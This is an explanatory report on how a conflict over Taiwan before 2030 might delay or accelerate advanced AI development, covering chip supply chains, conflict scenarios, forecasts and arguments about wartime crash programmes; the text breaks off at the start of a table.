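# How a conflict over Taiwan before 2030 could speed up or slow down the development of advanced AI

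## Taiwan's role in making AI chips, and what a conflict could look like

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people, roughly 130 kilometres off the coast of China. The Chinese government regards it as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's government rejects the claim and says only the island's people can decide its future. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based there, makes most of the processors that train and run the leading AI systems. A conflict over Taiwan would therefore disrupt the AI industry, along with much else, and could change when far more capable AI arrives.

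People who have thought about this disagree on whether a conflict over Taiwan would speed up or slow down AI development. A shortage of chips would slow developers down, but a frightened government might spend enough to speed them up. The main effect might instead be on which country ends up ahead. Nobody has seen such a conflict, so the evidence comes from models, forecasts, war games and partial precedents. All of it depends on facts about how companies make the chips and what China might do.

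### From a design in California to a data centre

Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most AI processors, designs them but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors using software from a few specialist vendors, then send the design to TSMC. TSMC prints it onto silicon wafers layer by layer, over months. The finest layers need machines that print patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds them.

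The bare processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. This fast memory comes in stacks that sit right beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The stacks go to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts them beside the processor on a thin slab of silicon with very dense wiring that connects the two. This step, called advanced packaging, produces a working AI chip. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Other companies then build the chips into servers and ship them to data centres, many of them in the United States.

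The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The values below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026.

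| Step | Leading supplier or suppliers | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| AI processors | One firm (Nvidia) | about 86% | – |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Factories in Taiwan | 92% | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three makers | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
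| Cloud data centres | Top three firms | 63% | 1,410 |

The 92% figure for fabrication is probably out of date, because it goes back to work that Khan and colleagues published in 2021, before TSMC began making some advanced chips in Arizona. The packaging figure is from 2025, but it describes TSMC rather than Taiwan, and is relevant to a Taiwan conflict only because most of TSMC's packaging plants are on the island. The memory index implies that the two smaller makers split the remaining 43% about evenly, so memory buyers have another supplier if one of them fails, while packaging buyers mostly do not.

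Nvidia's 86% share matters less here than it might seem, because Google and Amazon, which design their own AI processors, also depend on TSMC. Switching to another designer would therefore not avoid the dependence on Taiwan. Memory chips made in Korea would also be of little use if no one could package them.

Akimitsu distinguishes two ways that trouble with an input can affect a product. The first is a price rise, which increases the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 2% of the cost, doubling its price adds only about 2%. The second is a loss of supply, which means the product can't be made at any price. Akimitsu makes this argument chiefly about minerals, which are a tiny part of a chip's cost. Memory and packaging are a larger part, so a rise in their prices would matter more. A blockade, however, would cause a loss of supply. AI companies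 could use their money to outbid each other for the remaining chips, but this wouldn't increase the number available.

The AI supply chain also has weak points outside Taiwan. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, so a conflict could cut off materials that never pass near Taiwan. Data centres also need electricity, and Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Where electricity is scarcer than chips, some chips would have sat idle anyway, so losing them would slow AI development less than the number lost suggests.

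### What chips have to do with AI timelines

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a shorter timeline means an earlier date. Two forecasters with the same view of the technology can give dates years apart if they have different levels in mind. The level used here is advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

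A more modest measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length means the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the AI takes. An AI with a time horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that would take such a person four hours. Researchers can measure time horizons now and plot them over the years, which they cannot do with AGI.

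AI chips provide compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI. The stock of compute is all the AI chips in working order, and the flow is the new chips that arrive each year. A war in Taiwan would reduce the flow, but the stock in American data centres would keep working, apart from the few chips that fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers own 100 units of chips and normally add 100 a year. If deliveries stopped for a year, they would end it with 100 units instead of 200.

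Developers also get more out of each chip over time, through better training methods and better data. This is algorithmic progress. Multiply compute by the gains from algorithmic progress and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic gains

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stock of chips doubles in a year while better methods triple what each chip achieves. Effective compute then grows sixfold, and with no new chips it would still grow threefold. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need chips. If a chip shortage limits those experiments, methods will improve more slowly too, and how much more slowly is one of the larger disagreements in this subject.

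Akimitsu cites a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that training compute had doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era, which means it quadrupled each year. Even a one-year halt would break sharply from that trend, although a developer can soften the effect for a while by giving a larger share of its existing chips to a single training run.

### Quarantine, blockade, invasion

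Analysts usually distinguish the forms a conflict might take by who acts and how much force they use.

In a quarantine, the China Coast Guard and other law enforcement agencies decide which ships may sail to Taiwan, with the military in the background. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the aim as showing that China can control access to the island without sealing it off. The CSIS researchers consider a quarantine more feasible for China than a blockade or an invasion, and more likely in the near term. Shipping would be affected first, as vessels face patrols and inspections and shipping companies have to decide whether to comply. China could choose from day to day whether to let tankers through with energy imports. If it did, factories could keep running. A quarantine of the sea lanes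 alone might barely affect AI chip exports at first, since finished chips are light and valuable and usually leave by air.

A quarantine would be hard to counter. Rickards (2025), in *China's Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade*, points out that Taiwan and its partners would need warships to stop a coast guard vessel from intercepting a freighter, and would then look like the side that started the fighting. If they did nothing and shipping companies complied, China's claim to control the island would grow stronger. In a CSIS survey of experts, only 13% of the Americans and 9% of the Taiwanese were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

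A blockade is a military operation to stop traffic to and from Taiwan. Asia Times' *Beyond the first battle for Taiwan* (2023), reprinted from a research institute of the US Naval War College, describes China concentrating on airfields and ports, especially on the west coast, and less on stopping ships at sea. It argues that China could keep this up indefinitely. Closing the airfields would trap finished chips on the island. A blockade would also threaten Taiwan's energy supply. According to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, the island imports about 97% of its energy and reportedly holds less than two months of coal and natural gas for its power stations, along with six months of crude oil. Those figures are a few years old and assume that the stores survive, but CSIS expects China to bombard them in the most likely blockade scenarios. Chip factories run day and night, and a power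 cut can ruin the wafers inside, so a blockade lasting more than a few weeks would probably stop production by cutting off electricity, even if no missile landed near a factory.

A blockade also carries more risk for China than a quarantine. According to The Strategist, Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said in October 2024 that Taiwan would treat a blockade as an act of war. The prospect of fighting could scare ships away from China's own ports, whereas a quarantine would probably disrupt Chinese trade little or not at all.

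In an invasion, China would land troops to take the island. Commercial shipping and air traffic would stop almost at once, cutting off energy imports. Much of the fighting would take place on the western side of Taiwan, which faces China and is home to TSMC's main factories. The factories would lose power, staff and supplies within days, even if the buildings were undamaged. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which publishes the joint view of the US spy agencies, expects a China–Taiwan conflict to disrupt tech supply chains and frighten investors even if the United States stays out (ODNI, 2026).

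A quarantine may be hard to tell from a blockade at sea, even though the two are clearly distinct on paper. In a CSIS war game set in 2028, whose summary is reproduced in Small Wars Journal, Chinese leader Xi Jinping chooses a blockade and sends out forces that include the coast guard. In the first week of a crisis, it might be that nobody outside Beijing knows whether a quarantine or a blockade has begun, but chip buyers would still have to decide what to do.

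### How likely a conflict before 2030 is

Much of the discussion focuses on 2027, the year the People's Liberation Army (PLA) turns 100. US officials have long believed that Xi told his military to be ready to take Taiwan by then, though China has never publicly confirmed such an order. A Reuters report of March 2026 in Defense News describes two official American views. In late 2025 the Pentagon described China as preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. In their assessment of 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and had set no fixed date for unification. The two views are compatible because being ready to attack is different from intending to.

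ODNI adds that China would prefer to gain Taiwan without force, that the PLA is making steady but uneven progress, and that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would carry a high risk of failure. The agencies expected Beijing to keep its pressure short of conflict in 2026. Their judgement about 2027 covers only an invasion, and they made no similar judgement about a blockade.

By autumn, American concern had eased a little further. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 October, is based on four unnamed sources, two of them current US officials. They called an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely because an anti-corruption drive has set back the Chinese military's readiness and Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. They thought China might turn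 more to force in 2028 and afterwards if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins again. The DPP then won 10 of 22 top posts in local elections on 28 November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, concludes that a DPP victory in 2028 has become more likely. The sources' reassurance therefore covers roughly the next 13 of the 37 months left before 2030, and the outlook for the rest has, if anything, got slightly worse.

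Recent military activity is harder to interpret, because Chinese military flights around Taiwan rose in November 2026 but were still fewer than a year earlier. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, tallies the Taiwanese defence ministry's daily reports and counts 232 flights in October and 294 in November. The November total was the highest of any month in 2026, but below the 402 flights of November 2025. The ministry also reported the highest daily count of 2026 on 2 November, at 49 aircraft. Connell's monthly figures add up to 2,558 flights for the first eleven months of 2026. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* reports 3,764 for the whole of 2025, even though it uses a narrower count, of flights into Taiwan's air defence zone. Flights had already fallen well before autumn. Ho and Morris, of the Asia Society's Center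 for China Analysis, found 51% fewer between 1 January and 19 August 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

China was more active farther from Taiwan. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) describes one of the PLA's largest exercises in the region, with an aircraft carrier near the Philippines and warships moving near Taiwan. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks the surge of October and November was more likely several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise. Observers in The Star's *What does China's massive warplane build-up say about its combat readiness?* (2026) saw the massing of fighters, transports and tankers at remote airbases as a possible test of logistics and command. In all of these interpretations China is practising, which it would do whether or not it had chosen a date for a conflict.

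China's coast guard may be the better thing to watch, because CSIS rates a quarantine as the most likely form of conflict. Since February 2024 the coast guard has patrolled more regularly around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island close to the Chinese coast, and Chinese official media have said that inspections there could extend to "the entire Taiwan Strait", according to CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*. The Daily Signal's *Beware the Red Wave of Chinese Military Activity* (2026) reports that on 5 July 2026 the coast guard announced "law-enforcement patrols" in the Pacific east of Taiwan. In November Connell recorded two such patrols east of Taiwan and four entries into Kinmen's restricted waters. A quarantine would require these kinds of movements, though none of this activity is itself a quarantine.

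Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, publishes probabilities for a conflict over Taiwan. Its main question on the subject is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, which the user casens opened in 2022. Each year in the question means "before 1 January of that year". According to the wording that traders quote on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a betting market tied to the Metaculus result, an invasion counts only if at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel deploy to Taiwan in order to take the main island. A blockade alone therefore does not count, but Metaculus has a separate question for that, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023).

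| Event | Date of the figure | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Does a blockade count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion (Metaculus) | Early 2025 | – | 25% | No |
| Full-scale invasion (Metaculus, separate subdomain) | July 2025 | 20% | 30% | No |
| Full-scale invasion (casens) | November 2025 | 10% | – | No |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan (casens, related question) | November 2025 | – | 13% | Only if it ends in control |
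| Full-scale blockade (Metaculus) | June and November 2025 | – | 40% | Yes |

These figures are all at least a year old. The 30% deserves the least weight, because the accompanying estimate for "before 2028" was twice what the main page had four months later. Either forecasters changed their minds or different people were answering. The 25% predates both the US officials' calmer view of 2027, which should lower it, and the November 2026 election result, which should raise it slightly. In a newer forecast, from June 2026, 19 people on Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* put the chance of an invasion by 2035 at 41% if China does not renounce force and 10% if it does.

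The 40% for a blockade comes from 90 forecasters, compared with 886 for the invasion question, and it did not change between June and November 2025, which suggests that few of them updated their forecasts. The question also covers only a full-scale blockade, so it would probably exclude a coast guard quarantine, the form of conflict that CSIS considers most likely, and there is no separate estimate for that. An invasion before 2030 looks unlikely, but people commonly insure against risks of that size. Some lesser form of coercion looks considerably more likely.

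Any of these events could change when advanced AI arrives by changing the inputs to AI development, how governments act, or the pace developers choose. Which of these changes would matter most, and would they all move the date in the same direction?

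## The case that a conflict would delay advanced AI

The simplest argument is that a conflict would delay advanced AI because developers would stop receiving new chips. Taiwan's factories would stop, and no other factory has the spare capacity to take over their work. Data centres would then stop growing, so training runs and experiments would stop growing too, and progress would slow for every developer, in China as well as in the United States.

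### From a stopped factory to slower progress

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists nine things that could stop TSMC's factories, including bombing. Taiwan's government, TSMC's own staff or the United States might sabotage the factories to keep China from getting them, and China might do the same if it were about to lose them. Engineers might refuse to work. Foreign suppliers might stop sending gases and spare parts, or disable the software in their machines from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on "real-time connection with the outside world". Even a quick and bloodless takeover could cut American developers off from TSMC's chips, since other countries would probably impose sanctions and China might keep the chips for itself.

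Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants outside Taiwan could take on some of the work, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the move to take years. Those factories would already be full, and a chip designed for one company's process can't be made on another's until engineers rework the design. They then have to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an online essay, gives a rough estimate that the chips the United States and China make at home amount to about 10% or less of the former world market. The essay also uses a growth rate from *AI 2027*, a forecast of fast AI progress, in which the leading American developer's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, an increase of 240%. If only a tenth of the chips needed for that increase arrived, the developer's compute would grow by 24% instead.

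The largest training runs could keep growing for a while, but only by taking chips from other work. If a developer normally uses a quarter of its chips for its biggest run, moving every chip to that run would make it four times larger. The largest runs have historically grown fourfold each year, so this would sustain the trend for only one year, and the developer would have no chips left that year for serving customers or testing new ideas. Fewer experiments would also slow algorithmic progress, though how much is disputed.

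A wider war could also delay AI even without a chip shortage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that many of the leading AI laboratories are in San Francisco and London, and that the field could be set back by years if thousands of experts there were killed, drafted or evacuated. Losses on that scale would require a much larger conflict than a blockade of Taiwan.

### Why new factories might not be enough

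The delay would be longer if people were the hardest thing to replace. Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast *ChinaTalk*, discussed this in 2022 with Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association (a US trade group), and Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy.

Breckenfeld asked listeners to imagine that Taiwan suddenly had no electricity. He said Google and Amazon would stop building servers, and cloud computing would basically stop growing. Companies would start on new factories in the United States, Japan and South Korea, which would take a few years at best. Even then the factories might run badly, because TSMC closely guards its knowledge of how to get very high yields from processes that its competitors find difficult. Breckenfeld thought that without TSMC's engineers, the rest of the world would be at least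 a decade behind.

Khan recalled TSMC's leadership saying that when something goes wrong in a Taiwanese factory, the best engineers can be in the room together, but getting them to Arizona takes two days and they arrive jet-lagged. Suppliers such as ASML also keep teams beside the factories, so some of the skill belongs to companies other than TSMC. Breckenfeld concluded that China could destroy Taiwan's chip industry but could not really own it, because the engineers would have to want to work for their new rulers.

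Schneider forecast that world chip production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". He thought Samsung and Intel would also struggle, because their factories need Taiwanese materials. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online post that cites the discussion, calls this "more apocalyptic" than another estimate, that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A reader of the post objects that the 15-year figure dates from 2022, and that the United States has since opened the Arizona factory and begun to address other weak points in its supply chain.

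The argument about skill is still good, but it supports a delay of several years better than a delay of 15. Arizona now has staff who know how to run TSMC's processes, which it did not when Schneider and his guests spoke. Khan himself expected some foreign specialists to leave Taiwan and take their expertise to factories elsewhere, though he thought this would take time.

### A war that comes before advanced AI

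A conflict can delay advanced AI only if it comes first. Many AI forecasts and scenarios assume that a war over Taiwan would be largely about AI, with China attacking the source of American chips because it sees the United States pulling ahead. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese leaders consider an invasion or blockade only because of the American lead in compute. Such a war would come when AI was already very capable, and a shortage of new chips might then make less difference.

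*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AGI. China's leaders may think their chances of success will get worse as the economy slows and the population ages, and Xi, who was 72 when the post appeared, may want unification as his legacy. The post therefore argues that there is a decent chance of a conflict before either government takes the prospect of AGI seriously, and that such a conflict "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI".

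The post criticizes forecasters for leaving out this possibility without saying so. It cites the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose "all-things-considered" forecasts don't mention a conflict. A forecaster may reasonably build a model that ignores wars, but a reader who takes its date as a complete estimate will expect advanced AI too soon. The size of the error depends on the chance of a war and the length of the delay. With a 30% chance of a war that causes a three-year delay, the average expected date is about eleven months later.

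The chance that the war comes first depends on whose AI timeline one uses. The post originally said that the *AI 2027* forecasters now expected AI to take off in the 2030s, but it was corrected after one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called this misleading. It now says that only some of them had median dates in the 2030s for AI far beyond human ability. Even a median in the early 2030s leaves almost half the probability before then. The post acknowledges that people who are confident that very capable AI will arrive before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

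Manifold traders' estimate of the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 has also fallen, from 37% when the post appeared to 32% by May 2026. But The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* reports a view that American actions in the Middle East could make Xi "more likely to strike later this decade or early next". AI developers would have more time to accumulate chips before a war in 2029 than before one in 2027, so the same attack would probably cause a shorter delay in 2029.

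### A 70% chance of avoiding derailment

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are unusual in putting a number on the risk. When they wrote their paper for an essay contest, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. This is a stricter standard than this report's definition of advanced AI. They divided the estimate into ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

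| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
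| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied a series of probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by the end of 2042. One of these was a 70% chance that war would not derail its development, which they based on two further guesses. They gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, with most of the risk coming from Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042. Together these give a 30% chance of derailment.

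The 40% estimate is based partly on other people's forecasts. Six experienced forecasters had put the chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths at 14% over five years, which becomes 36% over 15 years if the risk stays constant. The 40% also includes an adjustment for the effect of AI itself. A country that sees a rival close to AGI may expect to lose its export markets and military standing, and might attack while it still can.

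The risk of war contributes little to the low final estimate, which would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.6% without it. The 75% is the more relevant figure for a conflict's effect, because the 70% also includes the chance that no severe war happens. But the 75% is the chance of missing a deadline, not the chance of a delay. A three-year delay would miss the deadline if transformative AGI would otherwise arrive in 2041, but not if it would otherwise arrive in 2033. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a date near the end of their forecast period, and advised readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks.

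Critics objected mainly to multiplying the probabilities. Ten uncertain factors will nearly always give a tiny product, and several of these factors are likely to rise and fall together. For example, if the 16% for low running costs and the 46% for mass production of chips were independent, the chance of both would be about 7%. If mass production always followed once costs had fallen, it would be 16%. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, and people find it hard to imagine that future without falling back on present conditions.

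Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply in the paper that they accounted for this. Their 46% for chip production, for example, is much higher than the figure they would give without assuming progress on AI. They also apply the method to the year 2100 and get 41%, which shows that it doesn't always produce tiny numbers. Readers who think some factors are really one factor can keep the least likely and set the others to 100%.

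The war estimate may assume too much damage from an invasion, because if chip production had grown massively, much of the new capacity might be outside Taiwan. When a critic raised this online, the two called it a great criticism and said their odds of a Taiwan derailment might be too high because they were thinking of where factories are today. The objection is weaker for a conflict before 2030, since production has little time to move.

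### A small betting market

In December 2025, traders on the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance at 18%. The other 82% includes both a delay and no effect. The market's creator wanted to know whether the disruption to chip supply would outweigh the boost from military research.

Only 15 people had traded in this market, compared with 938 in the invasion market, so one or two of them could have moved the price a lot. They were betting play money, and the market does not close until 2070, so nobody has much reason to correct a bad price. If no war happens, the market is cancelled.

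The greater difficulty is that nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without a war, which makes it impossible to know whether the war shortened timelines. The creator plans to use a Metaculus forecast of the date of AGI instead. That forecast might move after a war because of an unrelated breakthrough. Rapid progress in AI might also have helped cause the war, in which case war and rapid progress would appear together even if the war itself slowed AI down. The 18% is best read as the opinion of a few interested people, most of whom found the argument about a chip shortage more convincing than the one about a military boost.

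### Where the chain could break

The case for delay is strongest for an invasion or a long blockade. Several things could weaken it:

- Taiwan's output might not stop, for example in a quarantine that let fuel through.
- Factories elsewhere might switch to AI chips sooner than expected. They would have no idle capacity, but AI companies could pay more than phone makers for the capacity that exists. They would still need somewhere to package the chips.
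- Data centres might have a backlog of chips waiting for electricity.
- Developers might move enough chips from serving customers to research to keep experiments going through a short conflict.
- Better methods might come mostly from ideas, or from AI systems doing research on the chips that already exist. Progress could then continue at a good pace with few new chips.
- The world might already have enough chips for advanced AI when the conflict starts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make their own prediction of a delay conditional on this not being so.

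A conflict could still delay advanced AI even if the chain of effects broke at one of these points. For example, if factories in Arizona doubled their output of AI processors, developers would still be short of chips after losing most of Taiwan's supply.

The ten-factor product also leaves out events that could speed up AI development, so war can only lower the total. One critic added three events that could put AI back on course for 2043, including an international race to build AGI, and gave each a 5% chance. This raised the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had not assigned any probability to such events, and they agreed that doing so was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. A war over Taiwan is one of the more plausible ways for an AGI race to start.

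## The case that a conflict would bring advanced AI forward

A war could speed up AI even if it cut off most new chips, provided governments and developers pushed much harder with the chips they had. Governments might pay for AI as a weapon or make rival companies pool their compute. Officials and companies might drop the rules and pauses that slow development in peacetime. Fear of losing might also lead each side to take risks it would otherwise refuse.

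Few writers make the full argument that a war over Taiwan would bring advanced AI forward. Most who write about such a war expect it to slow AI down. Writers who want or expect a state-led crash programme mostly have a peacetime race with China in mind, so anyone making the full argument has to combine their reasoning with what has been written about a war.

### Paying for AI as a weapon

The best-known proposal for a crash programme comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which would require suppliers to fill orders with that rating before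 all others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The US-China commission was not writing about a war when it called for a race to AGI. That call was once its top recommendation, but in 2025 its first recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The race to AGI still has senior supporters on the commission. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the commissioners who discussed it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), were chair and vice chair by the time of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

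Other Americans who want to beat China would give the state a smaller role. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Congressman Brian Babin (2026) argued that the race depends on smart policy, not government control. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, reports that a forecasting exercise found a new Manhattan Project infeasible, given the administration's view of the state's role in the economy. The op-ed recommends following the model of the American Covid vaccine programme, in which the government supported private companies and left development to them.

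A war could change these views quickly. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks.

Government spending would bring advanced AI forward only if developers could still buy what they needed. A DX rating could put their orders ahead of those from phone and car makers at factories in the United States, but it has no force in Taiwan, and weapons makers would want the same priority. The government would also have to spend more than private investors withdrew. If it did, the faster pace could last as long as Congress kept funding it.

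The money would also have to go to advanced AI rather than to narrower military systems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how the war in Ukraine cut the development time of AI-enabled weapons from years to months, and how armed forces elsewhere then moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones. This is good evidence that war speeds up military AI, but weaker evidence that it speeds up advanced AI, because a drone doesn't need general abilities to find its own target. A government that expected to fight for only a few months might reasonably buy drones and put off investing in AGI.

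### Pooling compute

The leading American developers each own a share of the country's AI chips and repeat much of each other's work. Aschenbrenner expects the government to end this. In his forecast, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site where they can use every available AI chip. He thought this would be under way by 2027 or 2028 even without a major war, because officials would come to see AI as decisive for national security. The laboratories were still competing in December 2026. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to his essay, finds his premises about AI's progress and military importance believable but denies that they must lead to a state takeover.

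Pooling the companies' chips would speed up AI development only once. Arden Berg and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that it would put the growth of training compute about a year ahead of schedule, and that a full national project would put it two years ahead (*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, 2025). A merged team could also combine the companies' secret methods, but again only once. After that, the project would grow no faster than its supply of chips allowed.

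The merger would bring advanced AI forward only if companies handed over their chips and secrets without months of argument, and the combined team could use chips spread over many data centres. The government would also be relying on a single team to choose the right research. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a project that monopolised compute might in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. If the project's leaders chose a poor method, there would be no rival to try a better one.

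### Dropping rules and pauses

The United States has few binding restrictions on AI development that it could waive in a conflict. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* names just one federal regulation aimed specifically at developers of frontier models, an order requiring them to share safety test results, which had been overturned by 2025. Permits are a bigger obstacle, since new power plants wait years for a grid connection. Waiving them would let developers switch on any chips that were idle for lack of electricity. Once those chips were running, though, a country short of chips would have little use for more power.

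A war over Taiwan could end voluntary restraint in AI development within days, because no law requires it. Such restraint became more important in 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The same month, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) described a voluntary safety accord between the US government and major technology companies.

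A war that ended AI developers' current restraint would not bring advanced AI forward by much. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). But a war would have a larger effect if developers were holding back more when it began. If the leading developers had agreed by 2028 to slow down for several years, a war that broke the agreement could bring advanced AI forward by years compared with continued peace.

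Such an agreement might not survive a war, because even its supporters worry about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. But if the deal failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

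Governments can also use emergency powers to slow AI down. The US government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop research on the next one, but the episode shows that officials who take control of AI may not always want to speed it up. In a war, they might fear leaks and accidents more than they do now.

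### Taking more risks

Even if a government has no rules to waive, developers choose how long to test a model, how closely to supervise it and how much of their research to hand over to it. A government that expected to lose a war might tell them to hurry. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see warning signs in a new system and consider a three-month delay, then learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

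Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and he expects the consequences to get worse as AI becomes more capable. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, an American research institute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the post predicting that a war would slow AI overall, suggests that if leaders recognised the importance of AGI during the fighting, they might start secret crash programmes with little room for safety research or cooperation.

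A chip shortage could increase the pressure on developers not to pause. An American developer with a year's lead can stop for three months to fix a dangerous model and still be ahead. A reader commenting on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* points out that if the United States lost its chip supply from Taiwan and China caught up in compute, neither country's leading developer would have such a lead.

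Risk-taking could speed up development for years, and the gains might build on each other if developers let AI systems do more of the research. But it would bring advanced AI forward only if caution had been slowing developers a lot and any accidents that came from dropping it did not slow them more. A war would also add less speed if both countries were already racing in peacetime, and some caution has probably gone already. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has opposed rules on copyrighted material by appealing to the race with China, and that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds a widespread belief in the United States that a race is already under way.

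### Money cannot buy chips that nobody is making

Berg and Ho assume in their two-year estimate that Nvidia can deliver the hardware. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan would make delivery less likely, though it might also make the government more determined to push ahead.

Wartime determination to build advanced AI helps most if advanced AI is already close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. In a war, pooling existing chips makes it four times larger at once, but it then grows only 1.5-fold a year because few new chips arrive. Methods improve at the same rate in both cases, so this example leaves them out.

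| Size of run that advanced AI needs, compared with today's largest | Time in peace | Time in war |
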